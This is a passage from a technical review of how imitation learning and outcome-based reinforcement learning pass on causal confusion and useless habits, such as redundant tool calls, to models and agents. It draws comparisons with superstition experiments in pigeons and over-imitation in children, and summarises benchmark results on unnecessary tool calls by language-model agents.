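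Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of each kind. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, the original model scored 54.79. It scored 51.04 after training on unguided responses and 20.21 after training on responses written with the solution in view. Because every response was correct, filtering by outcome would not have removed the harmful ones. The drop is a direct effect of imitation, but the harmful responses were also about six times shorter, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing checking and doubt from the effect of shorter responses.

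Another method tested, SDPO, has the student write its own response while a copy of the model that can see the solution supplies the preferred next token. This resembles counterfactual teaching, yet it lowered AIME24 performance by about 40%. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each attempt against others at the same task, raised performance slightly.

One likely reason is that an informed teacher doesn't need to look for information. Suppose players in the box game may lift a corner of one lid before choosing. The expert never lifts a lid because it already knows where the prize is. A student that copies this expert perfectly, even in situations the student reached by itself, won't lift one either and will find the frog half the time. Fixing self-delusion stops the student from believing its guesses but doesn't teach it to check them. For a tool-using agent, the missing check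 could be a search or a file read. The method in *From Patches to Trajectories* includes a check against leaked answers.

Other work reports similar failures. In *CEPO* (2026), SDPO and a related method scored below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) attributes early gains followed by collapse to training the student to match a teacher whose predictions depend on information the student lacks. It proposes using the task reward to determine whether to encourage or discourage a response, and using the teacher only to adjust the size of each token's update.

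But privileged information isn't always harmful. Kim and colleagues note that SDPO rapidly improved training scores in chemistry, and they suggest that short, confident answers work when the tasks are similar enough. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, proposes that the information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees when it acts. By that standard, deleted reasoning may be less of a problem than a deleted system prompt, because a student can often work out what the teacher deduced from the conversation but can't deduce a rule that appears nowhere in it.

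Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested this with tool-using agents in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. They fine-tuned three student models on successful trajectories from DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, with and without its reasoning. The tasks were travel planning and simulated customer service for a shop.

| Student | Travel planning, with reasoning | Travel planning, without | Shop, with reasoning | Shop, without |
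| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.35% | 2.40% | 15.2% | 0.68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.1% | 20.8% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 29.8% | 16.5% | 12.8% |

Removing the reasoning badly hurt the Llama model, which had scored zero on both tasks before training. It had no consistent effect on the Qwen models, which could already do some of the tasks and may have been able to supply their own reasoning.

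Penaloza and colleagues also trained students with a teacher that could see information taken from a successful attempt, such as its tool calls. Their version of on-policy self-distillation combines such a teacher with a task reward. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 37.5% on travel planning and 27.3% on the shop tasks, compared with 27.5% and 23.9% for reinforcement learning alone. A student can often recover the details in those tool calls by questioning the customer or calling the tools itself, so the results fit the review's rule. But the reward also penalized wrong guesses, and that penalty may be what protected the students.

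## Can interventions recover the true causes of an expert's actions?

When the record contains everything the expert used plus a misleading input, the developer needs to find that input and remove it. This is easier than dealing with a record that lacks something the expert knew. A person can see that a dashboard light doesn't make anyone brake, but a program that receives thirty unlabelled numbers per frame can't, and prediction error is a poor guide to which inputs are misleading.

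Statistical tests for causation can fail on these recordings too. A standard test counts an input as a cause if it still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, the task with the car in the valley. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, and the nuisance variable added 0.027. The nuisance variable is the previous action, which the test already takes as known, so its true figure is zero and the 0.027 is estimation error. The real causes add almost nothing because the car follows fixed physics, so its previous state and action already determine where it is now. The test would therefore find no causes of the expert's actions.

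### One network, eight policies

De Haan and colleagues use experiments instead. Each input is either a cause of the expert's action or a nuisance variable, so n inputs allow 2^n combinations, which they call causal graphs. MountainCar has three inputs (position, velocity and the added previous action), so it has eight candidate graphs. Hopper, the one-legged robot, has 14 inputs and 16,384 graphs, too many to train a separate network for each.

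They train a single network that can act as any of the candidates. For every training example, the program flips a coin for each input and replaces the losing inputs with zeros. The network also receives the list of coin flips, so it can tell a hidden velocity from a velocity that really is zero:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

X is the list of inputs, and G is the mask, which has a one for each input kept and a zero for each input hidden. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the square brackets join the masked inputs and the mask into one list. Suppose the position is −0.5, the velocity is 0.02 and the previous action is 1. With the mask (1, 1, 0), the network receives −0.5, 0.02, 0, 1, 1, 0 and has to predict the expert's action without access to the previous action.

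This stage is ordinary behaviour cloning on the original demonstrations. Afterwards, the developer can choose a mask by hand and get the policy that relies only on the inputs the mask keeps. Determining which mask to choose requires new evidence.

### Running the policies

One way to get the evidence is to let the policies act and see how well they do. De Haan and colleagues call this policy execution:

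1. Give every input a weight of zero, which means a 50% chance of being kept.
2. Draw a mask, run its policy for one full attempt and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression of reward on the masks tried so far, and use the coefficients as the new weights.
4. Draw the next mask with these weights, so that inputs associated with higher reward are more likely to stay.
5. After a fixed number of attempts, return the most probable mask.

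The table shows invented rewards for MountainCar, where a reward closer to zero means that the car got out sooner.

| Position | Velocity | Previous action | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hidden | hidden | hidden | −200 |
| hidden | hidden | kept | −200 |
| hidden | kept | hidden | −160 |
| hidden | kept | kept | −190 |
| kept | hidden | hidden | −200 |
| kept | hidden | kept | −200 |
| kept | kept | hidden | −130 |
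| kept | kept | kept | −180 |

Averaged over the other inputs, keeping the position raises the reward by 10, keeping the velocity raises it by 35, and keeping the previous action lowers it by 20. The chance of keeping an input in the next draw is σ(w/τ), where w is the input's weight, τ controls how quickly the search settles on a mask, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With τ = 10, the chances are 0.73, 0.97 and 0.12. The most probable mask therefore keeps position and velocity and hides the previous action, and it is also the best mask in the table.

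With three inputs, a developer could try all eight masks. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion masks, but the regression has only 31 numbers to fit because it assumes that each input's contribution adds to the others. Position violates that assumption in the table. When the previous action is hidden, position adds 30 points if velocity is visible and nothing if it isn't. The regression still gives position a positive weight, but it could miss an input that helps only in a rare combination.

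De Haan and colleagues show that this search is a small reinforcement-learning problem in which the only decision is the choice of mask. The policy therefore learns its behaviour by imitation, while reward determines which inputs it uses. The search selects the inputs that make the policy succeed, which could in principle differ from those that caused the expert's actions.

### Asking the expert

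The other way to get evidence is to put questions to the expert, and most questions would be wasted. If a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is on, a policy that watches the road and a policy that watches the light both brake, so the expert's answer can't separate them. If the light is on and the road is empty, one answer is enough. The query loop looks for situations of the second sort:

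1. Run policies with randomly drawn masks and store the situations they reach.
2. In each situation, measure how much the policies disagree.
3. Ask the expert what to do where the disagreement is greatest.
4. Draw masks, score each one by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers, and fit the weights by regression as before.
5. Return the most probable mask.

The measure of disagreement is D(X) = E_G[KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))], where π_mix is the average of all the policies, KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and E_G averages over masks.

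### Tens of attempts

On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution took tens of attempts to recover most of the performance lost to the extra input. De Haan and colleagues found that the masks kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. The demonstrations and the trained network stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the choice of inputs. The Grand Theft Auto experiment did not include this test.

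GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) reached a similar reward on Hopper after about 1,500 attempts. It trains a policy in the environment until a second network can't distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The added input made no significant difference to GAIL, which suggests that practice in the environment can remove the confusion without a search for causes, if such practice is feasible.

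Atari games needed an extra step, because a single pixel is neither a cause nor a nuisance variable. De Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each screen into 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown, then applied the masks to those numbers. Compression alone lowered performance somewhat. Compared with that lower baseline, policy execution removed the harm in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro. In Pong, De Haan and colleagues also replaced the numbers that the search had marked as nuisance variables with random values and turned the result back into images. The printed digit showing the last action changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed in the same place.

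Expert queries worked less well. They improved the confounded policies on MountainCar and Hopper but closed only part of the gap, and they did not help on Atari. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for a high score.

De Haan and colleagues needed far fewer expert labels than DAgger to reach a similar reward, because they used the labels only to choose among policies that their network had already learned. DAgger runs the current policy, has the expert label the situations it reaches, adds those examples to the training set, retrains and repeats. It collects examples in which the misleading input gives the wrong action, without trying to identify that input. For example, if the policy keeps braking at a green light, the expert labels that situation "throttle", and enough such labels break the correlation between braking and having just braked.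 DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach a similar reward.

### When no single input is to blame

This approach assumes that each input represents a single variable. De Haan and colleagues tested that assumption by applying a fixed random rotation to the three MountainCar inputs, which turned each one into a blend of position, velocity and previous action. No mask could then hide the previous action without also hiding part of the car's motion. In this task, which has only three inputs, blending lowered the reward modestly after 30 policy executions, from −137 to −145, and more after 20 expert queries, from −140 to −165.

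The problem is harder when a robot has to infer its speed from successive joint positions, because those positions also reveal its last action. Wen and colleagues compared several remedies on such tasks, training students to imitate experts that had learned by reinforcement learning.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning with history | 293 | 592 | 820 |
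| De Haan and colleagues' masks, 100 interactions | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The masks did worse than plain cloning in all three, and Wen and colleagues couldn't run them on two robots with more inputs. They attribute this to a failure to separate the inputs. A rival's implementation isn't the fairest test of a method, but the result is what we would expect from the rotated MountainCar.

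Wen and colleagues' own method needs neither an expert nor an environment, but the developer must know in advance that the previous action is the source of the confusion. One part of the policy turns the observations into an internal summary, and a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from that summary. Training then rewards the policy for summaries that make the adversary predict poorly. But a summary with no trace of the previous action would be of little use for predicting the next one, because the two are usually similar. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the correct next action, so that training penalizes only what the summary reveals about the previous action beyond what the next action already reveals. A further penalty discourages unnecessary information in the summary.

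In Hopper, training against the adversary alone raised the error in predicting the expert's next action about tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.0095, but it also more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683.

The method scored 671 on a simulated humanoid, compared with the expert's 4,963, and Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet when the policy works from images. DAgger with 1,000 queries did even better than the method on Walker2d, so the adversarial method is mainly useful when no expert is available to answer queries.

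### Other places to get the missing information

Sometimes the recordings can't reveal the true causes of an expert's actions, even in principle. Suppose a robot learns to fetch a cup that always stands 20 cm to the left of a bowl. "Go to the cup" and "go 20 cm to the left of the bowl" fit every demonstration equally well, and so does any blend of the two. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear policies in *CIVIL*. If W* holds the expert's true weights and V is any set of weights that gives zero on all the recorded inputs, then W* and W* + V produce identical actions in the recordings. They produce different actions when somebody moves the bowl. Later remedies differ mainly in where they get the information needed to tell such policies apart.

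The least demanding method uses only the demonstrations and the general assumption that a policy shouldn't rely on any single object. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) describes OREO, which first trains a network to sort regions of the screen into visual types, so that the paddles in Pong tend to share one type and the score digits another. During cloning, OREO hides each type with probability one half, wherever it appears. It was tested on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. The mean was 105.6% for OREO and 73.2% for plain cloning. The medians were much closer, at 51.2% and 44.1%, so a few games account for much of the difference. De Haan and colleagues' network scored 71.7%, but it was tested without the search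 meant to choose its mask.

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, object that OREO weakens the policy's attention to a nuisance variable without eliminating it. Their alternative needs control over how each demonstration begins. Later in a demonstration, almost all variables correlate because they share a past. At the first moment, the only shared cause is whatever set up the scene, and the experimenter can remove it by setting the starting state at random. The algorithm then checks each input for a possible route from the state to the expert, masking the input unless some state variable correlates with both it and one of the expert's next few actions.

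In Pfrommer and colleagues' version of CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, a coloured square displays the previous action. At a randomized start, the square's colour is unrelated to the pole's angle or speed, so the algorithm masks the square. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and under several assumptions, the procedure almost never masks a true cause, though it may leave some nuisance variables in. They report loss curves over five runs but no single summary score. The masked policy clearly beat plain cloning on CartPole and on a two-jointed arm, and came close to a policy whose square the experimenters had covered by hand. A gap remained on the arm, probably because the network had not separated its inputs cleanly. The method needs only demonstrations from the expert and no reward, but it also requires the true starting state of each demonstration.

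Human gaze can also show what matters. *GABRIL* uses an eye tracker to record where human players look, and penalizes the policy when its visual activity falls elsewhere. The tracker is needed only in training. Over 15 Atari games with the previous action on the screen, this raised the score by an average of 27.1% over plain cloning, compared with 11.3% for OREO. OREO's own paper suggests a larger gain, but the games, demonstrators and averaging method all differ. In a driving simulator, *GABRIL*'s gain over cloning was about 8%. Gaze shows which part of the scene the expert attended to but gives little evidence of whether the past mattered, and *GABRIL* does not claim to solve the copycat problem.

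Dai and colleagues have the teacher stick printed markers on the relevant objects and name them aloud. Their software blanks out the rest of each image while the policy learns. It then trains another network to extract the same features from the full image, so that the robot can work without markers. Ten volunteers taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes on each method. Policies trained with markers succeeded in over 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for plain cloning, although plain cloning had slightly more demonstrations. Eight of the ten volunteers had worked with robots before. A less practised teacher might forget an object or name the wrong one, and the policy would then learn from images with a true cause blanked out.

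### Agents that can start again

A MountainCar policy has three inputs, while a language-model agent's context can run to many thousands of tokens. The same fact may appear in the task description, a file and a tool's output, so hiding one copy may change nothing. Hiding an earlier tool call may also hide what it found, which makes earlier calls more like the robot's joint positions than the dashboard light.

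A developer could mask larger pieces, such as the system prompt, each tool description or each earlier call, and regress success on which pieces were present. With ten pieces, the regression would have to estimate only ten weights and an intercept. But de Haan and colleagues trained their network with random inputs missing, so it had learned to act without them. A language model without such training might fail because gaps in its context are unfamiliar, and the regression would then overstate the missing piece's importance.

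Running the agent again is much easier. Many coding tasks take place in a container that the developer can restore to its exact starting state, and the tests supply a reward without a person watching. Tens of attempts, which would be a lot for a car on a public road, are very few for a coding agent. The developer also controls the starting state, as Pfrommer and colleagues require, and can shuffle file names or the order of search results independently of what the task needs. Gu and colleagues intervened in this way when they renamed the available actions. These interventions work less well when the agent is talking to a real customer or buying something on a live website, because the developer can't return the customer or the website to its earlier state.

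Expert labels are also easier to get when the teacher is another model, as it often is, because the tens of thousands of labels that DAgger needed on Hopper would then require only computation. But the labels can't correct the teacher's own habits. If the teacher always opens a file twice, its labels will include the unnecessary second opening.

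## Why do useless steps survive when only successes are kept?

Outcome filtering makes a step rarer only if attempts containing that step fail more often than the rest. A useless step does not make an attempt fail, so the student can still learn its teacher's useless habits.

### What the filter does to a step

Bayes' theorem gives the share of retained trajectories that contain a particular step:

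P(step | success) = P(step) × P(success | step) / P(success)

If a step doesn't affect success and nothing else links the two, then P(success | step) equals P(success). By Bayes' rule, P(step | success) then equals P(step), so the step is as common after filtering as before.

Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 attempts and reopens a file in 600 of them. Half of those 600 attempts succeed, as do half of the other 400. Keeping only the successes leaves 300 attempts that reopen a file and 200 that don't, so the habit appears in 60% of the training set, the same share as in all attempts.

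Filtering for success removes even harmful steps slowly. Suppose a step occurs in half of all attempts and lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%. It still appears in 40% of the retained trajectories. If a student imitates those exactly, and the developer trains the next student on only the first student's successes, and so on, the odds of the step fall by a third with each round of filtering. After five rounds, the step still appears in about 12% of the retained trajectories, while a useless step that started out equally common would still appear in half.

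The filter also changes the data less when the teacher is good. If 95% of attempts succeed, it discards only 5%. A habit found in 60% of attempts then appears in 58% of the training set if every failure contained it, and in 63% if none did.

In coding data, *From Patches to Trajectories* reports repeated file views in the trajectories that passed the tests.

### When a useless step looks useful

Filtering can also make a useless step more common. Suppose the training data come from two teachers, each making 500 attempts. The strong teacher succeeds 80% of the time and takes the step in 90% of its attempts. The weak teacher succeeds 20% of the time and takes the step in 10% of its attempts. The step doesn't affect whether either teacher succeeds. It appears in 50% of all attempts but in 74% of the successful ones.

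| Teacher | Attempts with the step | Successes | Attempts without the step | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 450 | 360 (80%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Weak | 50 | 10 (20%) | 450 | 90 (20%) |
| Both | 500 | 370 (74%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

In the combined data, 74% of attempts with the step succeed, compared with 26% of attempts without it. The step appears in half of all attempts, but in 370 (74%) of the 500 that the filter keeps.

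The teacher's strength is a confounder, because it affects both how often the step occurs and how often the attempt succeeds. To estimate what would happen if someone forced every attempt to include the step, we weight each teacher's success rate by its share of all attempts:

P(success | do(step)) = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50

Forcing every attempt to omit the step also gives a result of 0.50. The whole 48-percentage-point gap comes from which teacher took the step.

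Task difficulty can have the same effect if a teacher takes a useless step mostly on easy tasks. It can also make a helpful step look harmful. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the teacher solves 80% of those whether or not it rereads the file, which it does 10% of the time. On the hard tasks, rereading the file raises its success rate from 20% to 30%, and it does so 90% of the time. Over all the tasks, attempts with rereading succeed 35% of the time and attempts without it 74%.

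Filtering cuts the share of attempts with rereading from 50% to 32%, mainly because it discards most attempts at hard tasks. But 93% of the successful attempts at hard tasks include rereading, so a student that can tell hard tasks from easy ones can still learn to reread when it helps. In the example with two teachers, a student that can't tell the teachers apart learns to take the useless step 74% of the time. A student that recognises the strong teacher's style from earlier steps and continues in that style takes it 90% of the time.

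### How a frequent habit becomes a fixed one

A student that matches its training data gives the second file opening a probability of 0.6. If the developer samples actions from the student's probabilities, the student opens the file twice 60% of the time. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable action, it opens the file twice every time.

Greedy decoding can also turn a minority habit into a fixed one. Suppose the teacher reopened the file 40% of the time and took each of three useful actions 20% of the time. Reopening the file was the most common single action, so greedy decoding selects it every time, even though the teacher usually did something useful. Language models choose tokens rather than whole actions, so the result in practice depends on the first token where the options differ.

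If this student then becomes the teacher for another model, all its attempts in that situation contain the second opening. P(step) is now 1, so P(step | success) is also 1, even if the step does harm. The filter can't favour attempts without the step because there aren't any.

### One reward for the whole attempt

Reinforcement learning might be expected to do better, because its training signal includes the outcome. GRPO compares a policy's attempts at the same task, which rules out differences between teachers and between tasks. Each attempt's score is:

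A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the successes score +1 and the failures −1. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's score. If the agent that fixed `parse_date` had been training this way, opening `dates.py` a second time would have received as much credit as the edit that fixed the bug. According to *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this indiscriminate credit encourages redundant steps.

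Under uniform credit, a useless step also scores −1 when it occurs in a failed attempt. Over many groups, the increases and decreases in its probability cancel, so training doesn't systematically make the step more or less likely.

In a small group, though, the updates to a useless step rarely cancel exactly. Suppose an agent with a working patch reruns the tests with probability 0.6 before submitting, and would succeed either way. Each rerun in a successful attempt makes reruns more likely, and each direct submission makes them less likely. These changes balance only if 60% of the successful attempts include a rerun, which is impossible with four successes. If three of the four include one, reruns become more likely by chance, and later groups will probably contain more of them to reward. The updates shrink as a habit becomes nearly universal or very rare, so it can stay at either extreme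 for a long time. If all eight attempts in a group succeed, every score is zero, and the group does nothing to reduce wasted steps.

Wen, Chen and colleagues measured the length of successful attempts after different kinds of reinforcement learning. In WebShop, successful attempts averaged 12.61 steps after GRPO and 5.33 after GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also gives credit to individual steps. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, they averaged 11.26 and 8.76. RLOO, like GRPO, gives every step in an attempt the same credit, but it averaged 7.11 steps in WebShop and 10.06 in ALFWorld, so uniform credit can't fully explain GRPO's longer attempts. The comparison also omits the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether GRPO added useless steps or failed to remove existing ones.

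A penalty for redundant steps may not remove them quickly either, because attempts without any can be rare. If an agent has a 10% chance of wasting each of 50 steps, only about 0.5% of its attempts are free of waste, and about 4% of groups of eight attempts contain one. Wen, Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, the training needed for a substantial cut in redundancy grows exponentially with task length. Their proof assumes that a policy learns nothing about redundancy from a group with no waste-free attempt. In practice, a penalty could still favour an attempt with two wasted steps over one with ten, so the problem is probably less severe than in their model.

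### Pigeons and accidental rewards

In 1948, Skinner studied accidental reward in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. He gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed clear rituals. One turned counter-clockwise around the cage, another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

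Skinner proposed that a bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this account as a positive feedback loop.

The habits could be persistent. One bird learned to hop from side to side, and after Skinner stopped the food it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit died out. When he restarted the food, the hopping returned. He then extinguished it again and restarted the food once more, but the bird began walking around the cage instead and never went back to hopping.

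A policy trained with an outcome-only reward is like Skinner's bird whenever it takes a useless step in an attempt that would have succeeded anyway. But in Skinner's account, the food mainly strengthened whatever the bird had just been doing, while GRPO gives early and late steps the same credit. GRPO also learns from failed attempts, which had no equivalent in Skinner's schedule.

Skinner's explanation may not even be right for pigeons. In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) gave four birds food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and recorded what they did each second. Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or did other things that varied from bird to bird. These activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward does not readily explain them. Later in the interval,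 each bird settled into one activity that usually continued until the food came.

In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. This was also their most common behavior when food arrived, so on Skinner's account it should have grown stronger. Instead it abruptly disappeared, and the birds began pecking at the wall around the opening. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it hadn't pecked in any earlier session. All four birds eventually pecked, which is also how pigeons eat.

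Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that reward selects among behaviours that other processes produce. Skinner disagreed. In a line quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, he called the effect of accidental reinforcement some of the best evidence for the power of conditioning, and said this was possibly why people had challenged it.

The same dispute can arise over a language-model agent. If a trained agent repeats its searches, the reward may have accidentally strengthened the habit, or the base model may already have had it, as in Qwen3.5-27B's 15-call run on the GAIA question. To attribute the habit to the reward, a developer has to count repeated searches both before and after training.

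### Children who copy what they can see is useless

Behaviour cloning needs no reward for the student's own actions, so learning by watching is a closer comparison. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 12 young chimpanzees and 16 children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstrator first pushed a tool into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then put the tool through a door in the front and pulled out the reward. One version of the box was opaque, and the other had clear walls, through which observers could see that the tool in the top hole could not reach the reward.

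| Who watched | Box seen first | Useless insertions, opaque box | Useless insertions, clear box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzees | Opaque | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees | Clear | 8% | 0% |
| Children | Opaque | 71% | 80% |
| Children | Clear | 80% | 75% |

The figures are median percentages of all tool insertions. Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied the useless action but largely dropped it once they could see inside. The children kept copying it, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward and had left the room.

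Psychologists call this over-imitation and disagree about its cause. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argue that watching an adult leads children to mistake the useless actions for part of how the object works. The children often kept copying these actions under time pressure and even after direct warnings. According to Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007), the researchers first taught children to ignore an adult's unnecessary actions, but the children still copied such actions when they later retrieved a toy turtle from a box. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls Lyons, Young and Keil's explanation the causal confusion account, a term that machine-learning researchers happen to use too.

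Other results point to social motives. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave tasks with familiar objects that needed little causal reasoning to 94 children aged five to eight. Copying of useless actions increased with age, which is hard to explain if children copy because they don't understand the objects. The older children also copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video. Yet people also copy useless actions without deliberate teaching or social pressure. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, placed a puzzle box at Edinburgh Zoo and had someone posing as a visitor open it with some useless actions. Most of the children and adults who watched, unaware of the experiment, copied all of the useless actions.

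A cloned student behaves like the children with the clear box. Even if its history shows that opening `dates.py` again returned the same text, predicting the second opening still lowers its loss. It can copy the step without a mistaken belief about causes or a wish to please anyone, so the comparison describes its behaviour but doesn't explain it. Some copied steps will also turn out to be useful checks, and the student can't always tell which ones from the trajectories.

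The animal and child experiments suggest how a developer might trace a useless habit to its source. The children usually copied the technique they had seen, pushing or dragging out the bolt on top of the box as their demonstrator had. Skinner's birds developed different rituals on the same feeding schedule, while Staddon and Simmelhag's birds all ended up pecking. By analogy, a habit that changes with the teacher probably comes from imitation, and one that varies between reinforcement-learning runs differing only in random seed probably comes from accidental reward. A habit that appears regardless of teacher or seed more likely comes from the base model. An agent trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement would need testing after each stage, because a reward based only on outcomes can preserve a habit that imitation introduced.

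## How many tool calls by language-model agents are unnecessary?

Counts of unnecessary tool calls depend on what "unnecessary" means. A call may be unnecessary because the model could have answered without the tool, because it repeats an earlier call, or because its result does not affect the answer.

Suppose a user asks an agent with a calculator for 235 × 48. If the model can do this multiplication reliably, it doesn't need the calculator, even if it copies the calculator's result into its answer. If it can't, it needs to run the calculation only once. If the model would answer 11,280 whatever the calculator returned, the result has no effect on its answer.

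*TACO* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, scores a tool call by having the model answer just before it and again afterwards. The score is positive if a wrong answer becomes right, negative if a right answer becomes wrong, and zero if the call doesn't change the outcome. The second answer also benefits from any reasoning the model does after the call, so a positive score doesn't prove that the tool's result helped.

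### What would show that a call is a ritual?

Describing a tool call as a ritual implies that the agent makes the call whether or not it needs the result, and that it learned this habit from its training records. These two claims need separate tests.

An experimenter can test whether an agent calls tools for their results by blanking the results, replacing them with something irrelevant, or putting the answer in the prompt beforehand. Each change makes the results worthless, so an agent that calls tools for their results should call less often. Blanking a result can't prevent the call that produced it, so it can affect only later calls and the answer.

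An agent's habit of making unnecessary tool calls could come from its training records, a reward or the base model. To test whether the records are the cause, a developer has to change them and see whether the habit changes too. Most of the available evidence concerns the behaviour rather than its origin.

### Removable calls on GAIA

Ye and colleagues checked individual calls in 221 trajectories from GAIA, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks. The trajectories came from Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B before they trained either model to make fewer calls. A call counted as removable if deleting it or merging it with a neighbouring call would not break the chain of evidence for the answer.

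By this standard, 183 of the trajectories (82.8%) contained at least one removable call, with an average of 5.7 each. Overall, 68.0% of calls were removable. The larger model did only slightly better, with removable calls in 80.2% of its trajectories, compared with 85.7% for the smaller one.

Ye and colleagues group the waste into three forms, which can occur in the same trajectory.

| Form of waste | Typical behaviour | Share of the 183 trajectories | Share of those with a wrong answer |
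| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new information | Searching for something irrelevant, rechecking a confirmed fact, or splitting one request into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated call | Making nearly the same call and getting nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Evidence gap | Ignoring a useful clue and searching elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The most common form therefore has the weakest association with wrong answers. But the table doesn't show how much harm each form causes, because a hard question can lead to both repeated searches and a wrong answer. Nine in ten of these trajectories contain calls that add no information, so the 42.2% is close to the error rate for the whole group.

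Repetition can cause failure when an agent makes almost identical calls until it reaches its limit of 20 and has no chance to answer. In separate GAIA runs, 17.6% of the 9B model's trajectories ended in a loop of at least three near-duplicate calls. In another failed attempt, only 5 of the 20 calls advanced the task. Six sets of search results linked to a World Bank table with the data the agent needed, but the agent never opened it.

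### How far can the judge be trusted?

An LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, assigned the labels. When Ye and colleagues used the same judge on a larger set of runs, they gave it the question, the correct answer and the whole trajectory. For each call, the judge wrote a one-line reason and labeled the call either "necessary" or one of five kinds of waste.

Ye and colleagues compared these labels with a mechanical rule that flags a call as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call and the two overlap by at least 80% in their arguments and 90% in their results. The rule flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls, and the judge labelled 99.8% of those removable.

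This is reassuring about repeated calls, but those are the easiest to recognise and make up only 16% of the calls checked. The rule can't test whether the judge was right about irrelevant searches or excessive checks, which belong to the most common form of waste. It also doesn't show how often the judge called a useful step removable. In the larger set, the judge labelled 61.0% of the 9B model's calls removable, close to the original 68.0%, but a judge with a consistent bias would also produce similar figures.

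The judge also has hindsight. Suppose an agent searches two archives for a document and finds it in the second. Someone who knows the answer can delete the first search, but the agent could not have known that it would fail. The 68.0% is therefore an estimate of the share of calls that could be removed from the finished trajectory, and even a good agent could not have avoided all of them.

Ye and colleagues' training results provide some independent support. They trained the 9B model to make fewer calls, and at its most sparing setting it made 57.5% fewer than the original on the 37 questions that both versions answered correctly in every run. Many of the original calls were therefore avoidable. Across all questions, the judge had classed 21% of the eliminated calls as necessary, yet the success rate fell only from 40.2% to 39.8%. The trained model may have found other routes to the same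 answers, or the judge may have overestimated how many calls were necessary.

### Tool calls on easy questions

Taking a tool away is a more direct way to find out whether a model needs it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to check the difficulty of tasks in its benchmark, When2Tool. Most models can solve the easy tasks without tools. These include multiplying 235 by 48, naming the capital of France and predicting the output of `print(2+3)`. The hard tasks are almost impossible without tools.

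With tools available and no instruction about how often to use them, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, an average of 1.15 per task. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, made 1,482 calls, almost two per task. A model can make several calls on one task and none on another, so these averages don't mean that every task triggered a call. A small model may also need tools for some tasks that most models find easy.

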